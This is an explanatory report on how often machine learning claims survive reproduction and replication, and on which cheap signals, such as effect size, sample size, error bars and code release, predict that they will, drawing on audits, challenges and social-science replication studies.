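# Which cheap signals predict whether bold machine learning claims will hold up

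## What it means for a claim to hold up, and how to score a signal

Machine learning programs learn from data instead of following rules that a person wrote. Papers and company announcements in the field usually claim that a new system beats existing ones on some test. Checking such a claim properly can take weeks of work and a lot of computing, and new claims appear much faster than anyone checks the old ones. People deciding whether to build on the work or pay for it therefore tend to rely on evidence that is easy to collect, such as whether the authors released their code or what other experts expect. A modest research literature, much of it from outside machine learning, tests which of these signals correlate with a claim being right.

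A cheap signal is anything a reader can find out about a claim in minutes or hours without repeating the work. A claim holds up if it passes a later check by people other than its authors.

The typical user of such signals is a researcher or funder with an afternoon to judge one striking claim. In May 2026, for example, a Miami start-up called Subquadratic launched publicly with $29 million in funding and a new language model. Most large language models use the transformer, a 2017 design that compares every word in a text with every other word, so doubling the text roughly quadruples the work. Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ 1.1 Small* (2026) claimed that the company's design does up to nearly 1,000 times less of this comparison work on texts of up to 12 million tokens (words or pieces of words). In June, The Next Web reported that the claim had drawn comparisons with Theranos, the blood-testing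 company that collapsed in fraud, and that independent tests had then backed much of it. Anyone judging the claim in May had to do so without those tests.

Subquadratic made an architecture claim, that a new design replaces the standard one at lower cost. A capability claim is about what a system can now do, such as beat the best human players at Go, and the system's design may be of no interest. Either kind is bold when the margin over established systems would change what other people build or fund.

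Architecture claims tend to fail in the comparison with an existing method, called the baseline. The new system's score may be real, but if the authors didn't tune the baseline, the advantage shrinks or disappears once someone tunes it as hard as the new method. In other cases, the advantage exists in a small model but vanishes in a large one. A capability claim fails when the system cannot perform the claimed task on new cases. One common cause is leakage, where information from the test data reaches the model during training and inflates its score.

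One announcement can claim both that a program performs well and that its training method works in general, and a funder would want to know which claim the money is for. Under Jessica's blog post *What is a claim in ML-oriented research*, a commenter imagined a Go program that trains successfully with only one lucky seed, the number that fixes the randomness of a training run. Another commenter replied that new matches against humans would settle whether the program beats them. But the dependence on one seed counts heavily against the claim that the training method works in general.

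### Five checks on one model

"Survives a later check" could refer to at least five kinds of check. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), published in June 2025 by a team at the Singapore-based laboratory Sapient, has been through most of them. It is a very small network, with 27 million parameters (the numbers set by training). The team reported a score of 41% on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of puzzles on coloured grids, after training on only about 1,000 tasks. They attributed the score to a design they likened to the brain, with a slow module for planning and a fast one for detail.

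Reproduction means getting the reported result again from the same data and method. In *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, ARC Prize built on HRM's released code and approximately reproduced its reported results. ARC Prize runs the benchmark, so it was well placed to notice anything odd about the scoring.

Independent reproduction means getting the same result with newly written code. It is a harder test, and passing it is more informative. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) describes reproduction from a written description alone as strong on generality and weak on reproducibility, and the reverse when authors share everything. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) sorted 100 NeurIPS papers by whether an AI agent could run the released model, had to retrain it, or had to write the code itself. The best agent succeeded on 41% of papers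 in the first group and 15% in the last.

A programmer working only from the HRM paper could easily have missed either of two details and ended up with a worse model, which would have been a failure of the description more than of the idea. The first is an "outer loop", sparsely documented in the paper, in which the model takes its own draft answer back as input and refines it. ARC Prize traced much of the performance to this loop and found that allowing a single refinement raised the score by 13 points. The second is in the released code, which Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025) examined in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*. The model learns during training when to stop refining, but the evaluation almost always ignores that and runs the maximum number of steps, which also gave the best results in their tests.

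Replication tests the same claim on new data. ARC Prize keeps a set of tasks off the internet so that nobody can train on them. HRM scored 32% on these, down from 41% on the public tasks, and ARC Prize considered that a pass. Nobody had matched the two sets for difficulty, and a model that had merely fitted itself to the public tasks might have dropped to 10% or lower. Still, ARC Prize put the drop on the high side of normal variation, and a stricter reader could call the result a partial pass.

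A claim is robust if its conclusion survives other reasonable analyses of the same data. In machine learning, the most informative alternative analysis is often a fairer comparison, and the claim about HRM's design does not hold up under one. ARC Prize replaced the hierarchical part with an ordinary transformer of the same size and changed nothing else. The transformer scored within about 5 points of HRM without any tuning. HRM also used more computation, which may explain part of the gap. Ge and colleagues found a similar result on Sudoku, another of the original test tasks, where a plain eight-layer version did as well as HRM or slightly better and trained in 1 hour 48 minutes, compared with 4 hours 21 minutes for HRM.

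A method transfers if it keeps its advantage on other tasks, at other scales and in other code. On ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor benchmark, HRM scored 2%, which ARC Prize did not regard as meaningful progress. HRM also relies on an identifier learned in training for each puzzle, so it cannot be applied to puzzles whose identifiers it has not seen. *The Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, by jyesawtellrickson, reports that performance was fragile in a separate reproduction, especially on ARC-AGI-2.

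Whether HRM held up depends on which claim you mean. A tiny network can score around 40% on ARC-AGI-1, but the claim that the hierarchy is the reason looks false. A funder who dropped this line of work over the hierarchy claim would still have made a mistake, because the refinement loop turned out to be useful. The Tiny Recursive Model, a successor with 7 million parameters, reached 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize.

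Reproducing a result also repeats any mistakes in the original work, though HRM is not an example of this. Jessica describes a case from political science in which Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined four papers in which researchers claimed that machine learning predicts civil wars better than logistic regression, a much older statistical method. They reproduced all four rankings, but they also found leakage in all four papers, and after they corrected it, machine learning kept its advantage in only one. In one of the four papers, 95% of the missing values in the test data had been filled in using a procedure that mixed test and training data. None of the errors could be found from the text of the papers alone.

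Different fields use "reproducibility" and "replicability" to mean different checks, which causes confusion. In *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024) reviewed 101 papers and found eight topics under that one label. Their "replicability" covers both new code and new data, and "adaptability", their closest term to transfer, was the main subject of only 4% of the papers. The Center for Open Science, a non-profit that organises large projects to check research, admits in *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) that some of its own "Reproducibility Projects" collected new data and were really replications.

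### Scoring a signal

Suppose the funder has decided which check matters and now wants to know whether a signal predicts which claims will pass it. Medical researchers long ago worked out the arithmetic for diagnostic tests, which detect diseases instead of sound claims. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the method.

In a hypothetical set of 100 bold claims, 15 hold up, so the base rate is 15%. That is the chance we would give a similar claim of holding up before knowing anything specific about it. A signal is present in 70% of the claims that hold up and 30% of those that don't.

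| | Sound | Unsound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal present | 10.5 | 25.5 | 36 |
| Signal absent | 4.5 | 59.5 | 64 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of sound claims that carry the signal, and specificity is the share of unsound claims that lack it. Both are 70% here. The funder instead wants to know the chance that a claim carrying the signal is sound, which is 10.5 out of 36, or 29%. Such a claim is nearly twice as likely to be sound as one picked at random, but it is still more likely to be unsound than sound. A claim without the signal has a 7% chance of being sound.

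The likelihood ratio compresses sensitivity and specificity into one number: how much more often the signal appears among sound claims than among unsound ones. *Likelihood ratios*, a guide for clinicians, gives the formula as sensitivity divided by one minus specificity, so in this case 0.70 / 0.30, or about 2.3. Bayes' theorem then takes a simple form, provided one works in odds (the chance for, divided by the chance against):

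odds after seeing the signal = odds before × likelihood ratio

The odds before are 15/85, or 0.18. Multiplying by 2.3 gives 0.41, which converts back to 29%.

In a pool where 60 of every 100 claims are sound, the same signal is present in 42 sound claims and 12 unsound ones, so a claim that carries it has a 78% chance of being sound. The signal is as good as before, and only the pool has changed. *Utility of the detection of Plasmodium parasites for the diagnosis of malaria* makes the same point about blood tests, where the meaning of a positive result depends strongly on how likely the disease was before the test.

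Raising a claim's probability of holding up from 15% to 50% takes a signal with a likelihood ratio of 5.7, and raising it to 90% takes a ratio of 51. For comparison, *Bayes' theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values* reports that laboratories commonly require a ratio of at least 3 before they treat a test as grounds for a positive diagnosis. Two signals with a ratio of 2.3 each would together raise 15% to 49%, but only if they are independent both among sound claims and among unsound ones. That seems doubtful for most pairs. For example, authors who release code are probably also the ones who report several seeds.

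A signal's likelihood ratio does not depend mathematically on the base rate, but it can still change when you move the signal to a pool with a different kind of claim. Perhaps unsound bold claims are more polished than unsound ordinary ones. The signal would then appear in more than 30% of the unsound bold claims and would be weaker evidence.

Many signals take a range of values, such as the probability that a panel of experts gives each claim. Researchers usually score such predictors by AUC, the chance that the predictor ranks a random claim that held up above a random one that failed. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The yes-or-no signal in the example has an AUC of 0.70, counting ties as half, but a claim the funder shortlisted using it had only a 29% chance of holding up. AUC takes no account of the base rate, so a predictor with a good AUC can still produce a shortlist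 made up mostly of claims that fail.

The Brier score is the mean squared error of probability forecasts, so lower is better. A forecaster who gives 80% to a claim that holds up scores (1 − 0.8)², or 0.04, on that claim. Saying 50% every time scores 0.25, which people often use as the baseline. But when 15% of claims are sound, a forecaster who knows only that and says 15% every time scores 0.128. Using the signal to say 29% or 7%, as appropriate, improves this only to 0.116. Accuracy is even more misleading. Someone who calls all 100 claims unsound is right 85 times, while someone who follows the signal is right 70 times but finds most of the sound claims. Whether finding them is worth the false leads depends on what each test costs.

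### Why evidence from social science comes in

Measuring a likelihood ratio requires many claims for which somebody recorded the signal and somebody else then checked whether the claim held up. Machine learning has few such collections. Raff and colleagues call replication with new code "highly understudied". They suggest this is because machine learning's open-source culture makes easier checks available, whereas for social scientists replication is the easiest way to evaluate a result.

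The largest collection comes from SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a programme that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency funded from 2019 to find out whether people or machines can predict which findings will replicate. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), 865 researchers worked from claims in 3,900 social and behavioural science papers. They published the main results in April 2026.

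SCORE ran reproductions, robustness checks and replications separately, and its researchers found that the different measures of repeatability and credibility were only weakly related. Mixed records like HRM's therefore occur elsewhere too. Replication success also depends on the criterion used. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner and colleagues (2026) replicated claims from 164 papers and scored the outcomes in 13 ways. The success rate ranged from 28.6%, when the original effect had to fall inside the replication's margin of error, to 74.8%, when they pooled the original evidence with the new. The most common criterion, a statistically significant result with the same pattern, gave 49.3%.

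Jessica's comparison of psychology and machine learning gives some reason for caution about applying numbers like these to both fields. Psychologists typically fit a model to a small sample to learn something about people, and a small sample can mislead by chance. Machine learning researchers typically fit a model to a large amount of data to say how well it will perform on unseen data, and the main dangers are leakage and a neglected baseline. She does see a parallel between the neglected baseline and a control condition that the experimenter hopes will do badly. Signals that reflect how carefully people work are therefore more likely to be useful in both fields than signals that catch noise in small samples, which may well be less useful in machine learning.

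## How often machine learning claims fail when someone checks

A signal's value to a funder depends heavily on how often claims hold up in the first place, and published figures for machine learning range from under 10% to over 60%. The high figure comes from *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning* in The Gradient, in which Edward Raff describes reproducing 162 of 255 papers (63.5%) with his own code. The low figure comes from a July 2026 audit by SAI, a company that sells reviews of research papers.

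Much of the gap comes from what the checkers counted as a failure. A claim is falsified when a check contradicts it, and unverified when nobody has managed to check it properly, perhaps because the code is missing or the experiment needs more computing than the checker has. An unverified claim may well be true, so counting both as failures will make a field look worse than it is.

Nearly every paper fails if any objective error counts as a failure. *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026), a Chinese press article on AI checks of published research, describes a program built on OpenAI's GPT-5 that looked for such errors in papers from leading AI venues. It flagged at least one in 99.2% of them. More than half of the errors were in mathematics and formulas, and many would not change the conclusions. About 31% of papers at NeurIPS and 24% at ICLR, two of the field's three main conferences, had an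 error that might change how one reads the results. The program was wrong about roughly one flag in six, and it missed about four in ten real errors.

### The yearly challenges

For a long time, people argued about the replication crisis without knowing how large it was. According to *What we know about machine learning's replication crisis*, the computer scientist Genevera Allen warned that machine learning was adding to the replication problems of other sciences, but said she knew of the crisis from anecdotes and had no estimate of its size.

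Joelle Pineau of McGill University organised an early attempt to count these failures, the ICLR 2018 Reproducibility Challenge. Jessica recalls that Pineau had first raised the problem for deep reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Volunteers, many of them students, picked papers submitted to the conference and tried to reproduce their results. The attempts covered 95 papers, and the usual figure quoted is that 32.7% of them reproduced most of the work.

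This success rate is hard to interpret. A student who runs out of time before the end of term produces a failed attempt even if the paper is sound, which lowers the rate. But volunteers presumably avoided papers that needed a lot of computing or looked hopeless, which raises it.

The later challenges can't show how often claims fail because they no longer aim to produce a rate. According to the ML Reproducibility Challenge's *MLRC 2026* (2026) page, the event is now an official NeurIPS track with 16 accepted papers. The organisers ask for work that investigates published papers and adds new insights or tests how far the findings generalise. Participants choose what to examine, and reviewers choose which reports to accept. The share of successes among those 16 papers would therefore mostly reflect what reviewers find interesting, and it would leave out abandoned attempts.

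### The ICML 2026 Open Reproductions challenge

From 15 July to 2 August 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and alphaXiv, a site for discussing research papers, ran a far larger count as a challenge in which AI agents did most of the work. It covered papers from that year's ICML, the third of the main conferences. According to Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, 1,221 participants published 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers. That is about a third of the 6,352 papers ICML accepted, a total given by 陈 (2026) in *ICML 精选 Spotlight Poster 汇总*.

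A participant picked a paper and assigned it to a coding agent, an AI program that writes and runs code by itself. The organisers supplied a short list of claims for each paper. Their instructions, Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, told the agent to work from the paper and any released code, and to attempt an independent reproduction if no code was available. The agent had to run at least one substantial experiment if that was feasible. Otherwise it could run a small version and label the result "toy". It then published a logbook of its commands, outputs and findings for each claim.

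A language model, GLM-5.2, read each logbook and gave a verdict on every claim. Under Hugging Face's (2026) rules, a full reproduction or a full falsification earned two points, a toy reproduction earned one, and anything else earned nothing. Participants therefore had no reason to prefer confirming a paper to contradicting it, but they did have a reason to choose claims that were easy to settle. The organisers read the top logbooks themselves before awarding prizes, but probably only the model judged most of the others.

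Many papers test a method on a commercial AI model that is expensive to query. The rules also allowed an agent to substitute a similar open model and still earn full marks, as long as the original model wasn't the paper's contribution. This is a sensible way to save money, but it is closer to testing whether a result transfers to another model than to reproducing it.

Agents verified at least one claim in 51% of the papers and every claim in 266 of them, or 12%. In 23% of papers, at least one claim was falsified or contested. Abid also gives a total of 35,908 claims, or 16 per paper. The two leading contestants averaged between five and six claims per logbook, so the total probably counts a claim again each time another team tested it.

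Agents verified nothing in 49% of papers, and at most 23% had a falsified claim, so in at least 26% of papers the agents neither verified nor falsified any claim. Abid attributes many of the inconclusive cases to missing artifacts and small-scale tests. Some of those tests were almost uninformative. In *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, a logbook by one participant, the agent gave a model some maths problems and checked whether extra attempts corrected any wrong answers. It argued that this was a fair proxy for claims about better reasoning or lower running costs in most papers on language models. The extra attempts corrected none, which is no evidence about any particular paper.

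Some of the errors participants found were real. Abid lists a flawed theorem and a claim with counterexamples that short experiments miss because they appear only late in a run. In another paper, the loss function (the quantity minimised in training) differed between the text and the code. In a fourth, padding tokens (filler that makes texts equal in length) distorted the evaluation. Some authors the organisers contacted had confirmed findings and begun corrections.

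Reviewers later showed that other falsifications were wrong. Hugging Face froze all verdicts at the deadline, so the 23% probably still includes some of these errors.

Conflicts between teams are the best guide to how far to trust a single verdict. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. A commenter on a post by ProCreations, the second-place participant, recounted the public data and found 405 claims that the judge had marked verified in one logbook and falsified in another. For 142 of ProCreations' 267 falsifications, another agent had earned a "verified" on an identically worded claim.

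One of these was a mathematical statement about a parameter α, whose range ends at 2/3. ProCreations tested α = 2/3 at 60 widths and found that the statement fails there. The other agent tested four smaller values at three widths, found that the statement held, and attributed a miss at 0.66 to slow convergence. The judge accepted both logbooks because each contained evidence for its own conclusion. The commenter concluded that a verdict applies to the logbook, not the paper, and that seems right. The falsification also looks like the better experiment in this case, so "verified" can be as unreliable as "falsified".

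A falsified claim can also be trivial. The *Falsification logbook* for a paper on relational reasoning in language models marks all six of the paper's claims as false. The agent reached these verdicts in a few seconds by redoing arithmetic on the paper's tables, without running a model. One claim was that performance drops by 45% as the problems get harder, but the tables show a 35% drop. Another gave the wrong number of tasks for one part of the benchmark, which could be a mistake in the organisers' list of claims. The paper's broad finding, that models get worse as the problems get harder, could easily still be true.

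In the *Reproduction logbook* for a paper on training language models to reason, the agent verified five claims and falsified a sixth, that rewarding a model for its working, rather than only for its answer, reduces shortcuts and improves its reasoning. In the paper's released results for hard, unfamiliar problems, shortcuts fell from 46% to 38% or 25%, depending on the version, but the success rate over 128 attempts also fell, from 43% to 3% or less. The agent could read this drop off a table.

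### The SAI audit

SAI checked fewer papers and used a single procedure. On 22 July, while the Hugging Face challenge was still running, it published results for all 168 ICML orals, the 0.7% of 23,918 submissions that the conference selected for talks. The Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心 gives a detailed account in *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026). SAI's software reads a paper as a reviewer would, then downloads the code, models and data, runs the experiments and compares the output with the paper item by item.

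Of the 168 papers, 104 had released code. SAI completed reruns of 105, and 机器之心 does not explain why that is one more than the number with code. In the median paper, SAI reproduced 28% to 30% of the claims. It reproduced more than 40% of the claims in each of 34 papers, and more than 80% in 8 of those.

The press reported these last two numbers with different denominators. 机器之心 uses the 105 reruns, while 程 uses the 92 papers that had at least five checkable claims and opens by saying that 58 of 92 papers could not be reproduced. That 58 is 92 minus 34, so it counts papers in which SAI reproduced some claims but no more than 40%, along with any in which it reproduced none.

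Both denominators can be right only if none of the other 13 papers passed the 40% mark. That seems unlikely, because the median hardly moved when SAI lowered the minimum number of claims from five to three or one. The counts of 34 and 8 are probably out of the 92 papers. Using 105 instead would make little difference, lowering the share from 37% to 32% for the 34 papers and from 9% to 8% for the 8.

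Two of SAI's examples show how different the failures were. One paper claimed to train only 0.77% of the underlying model's parameters, but the released model had 6.31% of them trained, about eight times as many. That claim is false, at least for the released version. Another paper had a table of scores from a judge model, but the released code contained neither the judge nor any script that could produce the table. Those scores are unverified but might be accurate. Both cases lower a paper's score. 程 similarly argues that failing to reproduce a result does not come close to showing misconduct.

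SAI sells reviews like these, so an alarming result is good advertising. Its co-founder Chenhao Tan also studies the subject as an associate professor at the University of Chicago. According to the university, his team is working on an open AI reviewing tool and plans to have it verify claims instead of relying on the authors' results. The counts may still be right, but SAI chose what to treat as a checkable claim and how close a match had to be, and stricter choices would have made the result more alarming.

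### Missing files and small budgets

Both projects may have mostly measured how tidy authors' files were and how much computing power the checkers had. SAI's data allow a partial test of this. When SAI left out experiments that it had not run, had stopped early or could not fit on its hardware, the median share of reproduced claims rose from 28–30% to 42–50%. For papers with at least three checkable claims, the median was 42%.

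The objection is partly right. Unrun experiments account for between a sixth and a third of the shortfall, if the medians are roughly comparable. The rest has mixed causes. SAI's common problems included missing files, incomplete instructions and broken dependencies, as well as results that did not match. An experiment that runs can also fail because someone guessed a setting wrong, even though the paper is sound. Four papers relied on models that their providers have since withdrawn, so nobody can rerun their experiments exactly.

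Missing files are very common even among papers that release code. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, had an AI tool inspect the code for 100 randomly chosen papers. Of the 87 that had released code, only 8 had code that the tool could locate for every result it traced. If ICML papers are similar, hardly any could score close to 100% when their released files are rerun, even if their authors were honest. SAI's finding that only 8 papers scored above 80% therefore seems less damning.

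Cost is the other obstacle. SAI estimated the cost of completely rerunning each paper at Google Cloud's public prices. The median was about $8,900, 17 of the 105 papers would cost more than $100,000, and the most expensive would cost nearly $2.2 million. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) offered $20 of computing credit to each of the first 750 participants. That is $15,000 in total, which would not pay for complete reruns of two median orals. Participants could spend their own money, and the typical ICML paper is probably cheaper to rerun than the typical oral, but cost likely helps explain why so many tests were toy-sized.

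Failure rates also depend on the checkers' skill. RECLAIM's best agent failed on most papers even when it only had to run the released model, so the agents surely caused some of the failures in 2026.

Some of the biases make papers look better, though. SAI's rerun left out most of the 64 orals without code, and there is no particular reason to think their claims are sounder. A claim that rests on leakage would still count as reproduced. A judge that grades logbooks on the evidence inside them will also pass some claims that would fail a harder test, as it did with the statement about α.

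### A range for ordinary claims, and why bold ones may differ

Arranged from lowest to highest, the published figures show how much depends on the definition of success.

| Check | What counted as success | Share |
|---|---|---|
| SAI, 92 or 105 papers | More than 80% of the paper's claims reproduced | 8–9% of papers |
| ICML 2026 challenge, 2,226 papers | Every claim verified | 12% of papers |
| SAI, median paper | Claim reproduced, with unrun experiments as failures | 28–30% of claims |
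| ICLR 2018 challenge, 95 papers | Most of the work reproduced | 32.7% of attempts |
| SAI, median paper | Claim reproduced, without unrun experiments | 42–50% of claims |
| ICML 2026 challenge, 2,226 papers | At least one claim verified | 51% of papers |
| Raff, 255 papers | Result reproduced with newly written code | 63.5% of papers |

A defensible estimate is that a competent person or agent who manages to run an experiment from a leading conference paper reproduces the reported number 40% to 65% of the time. The lower figure is SAI's, excluding experiments that were never run, and the upper figure is Raff's. They are not strictly comparable, because SAI counted single claims and Raff counted whole papers that he had picked himself. If experiments that were never run count as failures, the estimate drops to around 30%.

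The share of claims that a check contradicts is much lower. The two leading contestants in the Hugging Face challenge falsified 8% and 14% of the claims they tackled, and other agents disputed more than half of the second contestant's falsifications. Both contestants had a strong incentive to pick papers they could settle quickly, so the share could be higher among the papers they avoided. Even so, a funder who hears that a result "could not be reproduced" should first ask whether anyone got a different answer.

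For a bold claim to hold up, its score must reproduce and its margin must survive a fair comparison. HRM's score was reproduced, but its claim about hierarchy still failed. Selection also makes bold claims less reliable. Many groups try many new designs, and the ones that appear to win by a wide margin will disproportionately be those with a lucky seed or a poorly tuned baseline.

A paper's prominence does little to ensure that its claims will hold up. *Why ML Conferences Have Lost Legitimacy* (Schaeffer, 2026) discusses a paper on min-p sampling, a method for choosing a language model's next word. The min-p paper was an oral at ICLR 2025 and the 18th highest-scoring submission that year. A labmate of Schaeffer's spent three months trying to improve on the method, then found that almost any sampler could be made to look best if nobody controlled for how much tuning each had received. *Position*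 (2025), which calls for conferences to set up a track for refutations, lists other leading papers that researchers have publicly contested, including one that won an outstanding paper award at ICML 2022. These are cases that somebody noticed, and we can't calculate a failure rate from them without knowing how many prominent papers people checked and found sound.

Bold claims could also hold up better than ordinary ones, because more people check them, which gives authors a reason to be careful, and reviewers have at least looked hard at the orals. SAI's results don't show whether this scrutiny helps, because SAI did not run the same audit on ordinary papers. The Hugging Face verdicts are public, so somebody could compare orals with other papers there, but the comparison would need to account for budgets because orals cost more to rerun.

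As a rough estimate, if the reported results can be reproduced for half of bold claims, and the claimed advantage survives a fair comparison in half of those cases, a quarter of bold claims would hold up. The second rate is a guess. If it were 30% or 70%, the share that holds up would be 15% or 35%.

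## The case for judging by sample size, effect size and error bars

If only about a quarter of bold claims hold up, a funder would like to identify them from the papers. The easiest signals to check are the sample sizes, effect sizes and error bars that authors already report. In social science, a statistical model that relies mainly on such numbers predicts which findings will replicate about as accurately as groups of experts do.

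*Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments* (Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues, 2019) pooled 131 pairs of an original result and its replication. The pairs came from four projects that had repeated psychology and economics experiments with new participants: the Reproducibility Project in Psychology, the Experimental Economics Replication Project and two rounds of Many Labs, in which many laboratories run the same experiments. A replication succeeded if it found a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. By convention, a result is significant if its p-value, the chance of a result at least that extreme if there were no real effect, is below 0.05. Of the 131 replications, 56 succeeded.

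For each pair, they recorded every objective feature they could find, without any theory about which ones should matter. The statistical features included sample size, effect size, p-value and power, which is the chance that an experiment detects an effect of a given size. They also noted whether the finding was a main effect, such as "the drug lowers blood pressure", or an interaction, such as "the drug lowers blood pressure more in women than in men". Other features included the paper's length, citations and number of authors.

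They then trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, each built from a random subset of the features. They used four fifths of the pairs for training and the rest for testing, and repeated this with different splits. The model was right 70% of the time, with an AUC of 0.77, compared with 57% for predicting that every replication would fail. No predictor could get close to 100%, because a replication with 90% power misses one real effect in ten. The model correctly predicted 80% of the failures but only 56% of the successes. Its likelihood ratio for a predicted success is therefore 0.56 / 0.20, or 2.8, which would raise a 25% chance of replicating to 48%.

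These scores could have been too high, because the researchers had also used the held-out pairs to choose the random forest over other methods. So they registered predictions for 21 more experiments, all published in *Nature* or *Science*, before anyone had repeated those experiments. The model predicted 71% of the outcomes correctly, with an AUC of 0.73.

The experts in the comparison were researchers trading in prediction markets, where a contract pays out if a finding replicates. Their prices correctly predicted 65.5% of the 55 replications that had both a price and a model prediction, and 73% of 104 when two later projects are included. On the 21 new experiments, the market's probabilities were closer to the outcomes than the model's, with an average error of 0.30 against 0.43. Matching the markets may also be an easy standard to meet. Replication Index's *Prediction Markets of Replicability*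 argues that the psychology project's markets did not do significantly better than always betting on failure.

The three most useful features were power, p-value and effect size, which contain much of the same information. A model that used only effect size and p-value was somewhat less accurate than the full random forest, but it did about as well as a linear model that used every feature (AUC 0.72). Removing the discipline labels barely changed the accuracy, probably because the other features already captured the differences between disciplines. For example, social psychologists tested interactions more often than cognitive psychologists did and found smaller effects.

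One of the ten most important features was whether a finding is an interaction, which a reader can often tell from the abstract. Only 8 of 41 interactions replicated, compared with 48 of the 90 other findings. Interactions made up 14% of the successes and 44% of the failures, so learning that a finding is an interaction cuts its odds of replicating to about a third of what they were. But interactions often need larger samples to detect, so some of these replications may have failed because their samples were too small.

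### The winner's curse

Small samples tend to exaggerate effects when people select results for being significant. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which 65% of all people prefer chatbot B to chatbot A, and a researcher asks 25 of them. A result in B's favour is significant only if at least 18 of the 25, or 72%, choose B. Every such result exaggerates B's advantage, and the experiment produces one only about 30% of the time. With 100 people, the threshold falls to 61%, which is below the true figure, and more than 80% of experiments reach it.

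If journals mostly publish significant results, the small studies they publish will mostly be ones in which chance inflated the effect. This is called the winner's curse, after auctions in which the winning bidder tends to be whoever most overestimated the value. It explains why sample size and p-value predict replication.

*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* reports that the median effect in the SCORE project, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. The effect shrank in 80% of papers. Some of this shrinkage was expected because the project replicated only positive results.

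A marginal result can still be right about the direction of an effect. *A Statistical Case for Qualified Scientific Optimism* (van Zwet, Gelman and Więcek, 2026) uses 16 collections of results from about 180,000 studies in medicine, economics, psychology and other fields to estimate what would happen if someone exactly repeated a study whose p-value was 0.05. The repeat would be significant in the same direction only 30% to 44% of the time, but the original would have the direction right 85% to 97% of the time. These estimates assume honest analysis without selective reporting. Getting the direction right is not enough for a bold claim, because a funder is paying for a large improvement and would be disappointed by a method only very slightly better than the old one.

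Berrar (2024), in *Estimating the Replication Probability of Significant Classification Benchmark Experiments*, did a similar calculation for machine learning. Suppose that program A beats program B on 29 of 44 datasets, which gives a p-value of 0.0488. If A's true win rate is 29 in 44, it has about a 57% chance of winning significantly again on 44 new datasets of the same kind. The chance is about 75% for a p-value of 0.01 and reaches 95% at a p-value of about 0.003. Replication Index similarly proposes ignoring psychology results with p-values above 0.005.

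Berrar's 57% is higher than van Zwet and colleagues' 30% to 44% because he assumes the observed win rate is the true one, whereas they allow for exaggeration. Their range seems the safer guess for a published result, although none of their collections come from machine learning.

### Sample size in test questions

In machine learning, "sample size" can mean the number of questions in the test or the number of times the authors trained the model. Suppose that a new system answers 73% of 500 questions correctly and the old one 70%. Each score is an estimate from a limited sample of questions, so each has a standard error, which is the typical distance between such an estimate and the true value. If the systems answered different sets of 500 questions, the standard error of the difference would be

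√(0.70 × 0.30 / 500 + 0.73 × 0.27 / 500) ≈ 0.029, or 2.9 points.

The 3-point gap is about one standard error, and two equally good systems would differ by at least that much nearly a third of the time. A test would need about 3,500 questions per system to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 3-point gap.

Usually both systems answer the same questions, which helps considerably. Questions that both get right or both get wrong say nothing about which system is better, so only the disagreements count. The standard method, McNemar's test, divides the squared difference between the two kinds of disagreement by their total. If only the new system is right on 33 questions and only the old one on 18, the result is (33 − 18)² / 51, or 4.4. That corresponds to a p-value of about 0.04, so the 3-point gap that looked like noise is now just significant. The more often the systems agree, the fewer questions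 are needed:

| Comparison | Standard error on 500 questions | Questions needed to detect a 3-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions | 2.9 points | about 3,500 per system |
| Same questions, same outcome on 80% | 2.0 points | about 1,750 |
| Same questions, same outcome on 90% | 1.4 points | about 900 |
| Same questions, same outcome on 95% | 1.0 points | about 450 |

A reader can do the unpaired calculation from the abstract, but the paired one requires knowing how often the systems agreed, which papers rarely report. Card and colleagues recommend that authors release their trained models and that benchmark organisers publish every system's predictions, which would make the paired calculation nearly as easy.

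Card and colleagues checked whether the tests in GLUE, a popular language-understanding benchmark, were large enough to detect the improvements claimed on them. On MRPC, a GLUE test with 1,725 items, a new system had to beat the best existing one by 1.6 points to have an 80% chance of a significant result. The average claimed improvement was 0.6 points. Two other GLUE tests were also too small, while the larger ones were mostly adequate. Most of the papers reported no significance test, and Card and colleagues estimated that only about half of the claimed improvements would have been statistically significant.

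Experiments with human judges were even smaller. Card and colleagues collected such comparisons from a 2019 language-processing conference and found that 69% used 100 items or fewer. They estimated that the most common design, with three raters and 100 items, would have less than an 80% chance of detecting a difference smaller than a fifth of the rating scale if raters disagreed by a typical amount.

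### Sample size in training runs

Training the same network twice with different seeds gives two different scores, so careful authors average several runs, often three. Suppose scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 1 point, and a paper compares three runs of a new method with three of the baseline. The standard error of the difference between the averages is √(1/3 + 1/3), or about 0.8 points. Because the variation also has to be estimated from the same six runs, the gap must be at least 2.3 points to be significant on the usual test (a t-test). The new method would have to be truly about 3 points better to have an 80% chance of passing. Detecting a true gain of 1 point with the same chance would take about 17 runs of each method.

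Error bars based on three runs are unreliable. If three scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, the true standard deviation could plausibly be from 0.5 to 6 points.

The winner's curse applies to seeds as well. If a lab trains 20 variations on a baseline three times each, and none of them helps, the best will still look 1.1 points better than the baseline on average. If the paper describes only that one, readers can't tell that the lab tried 19 others.

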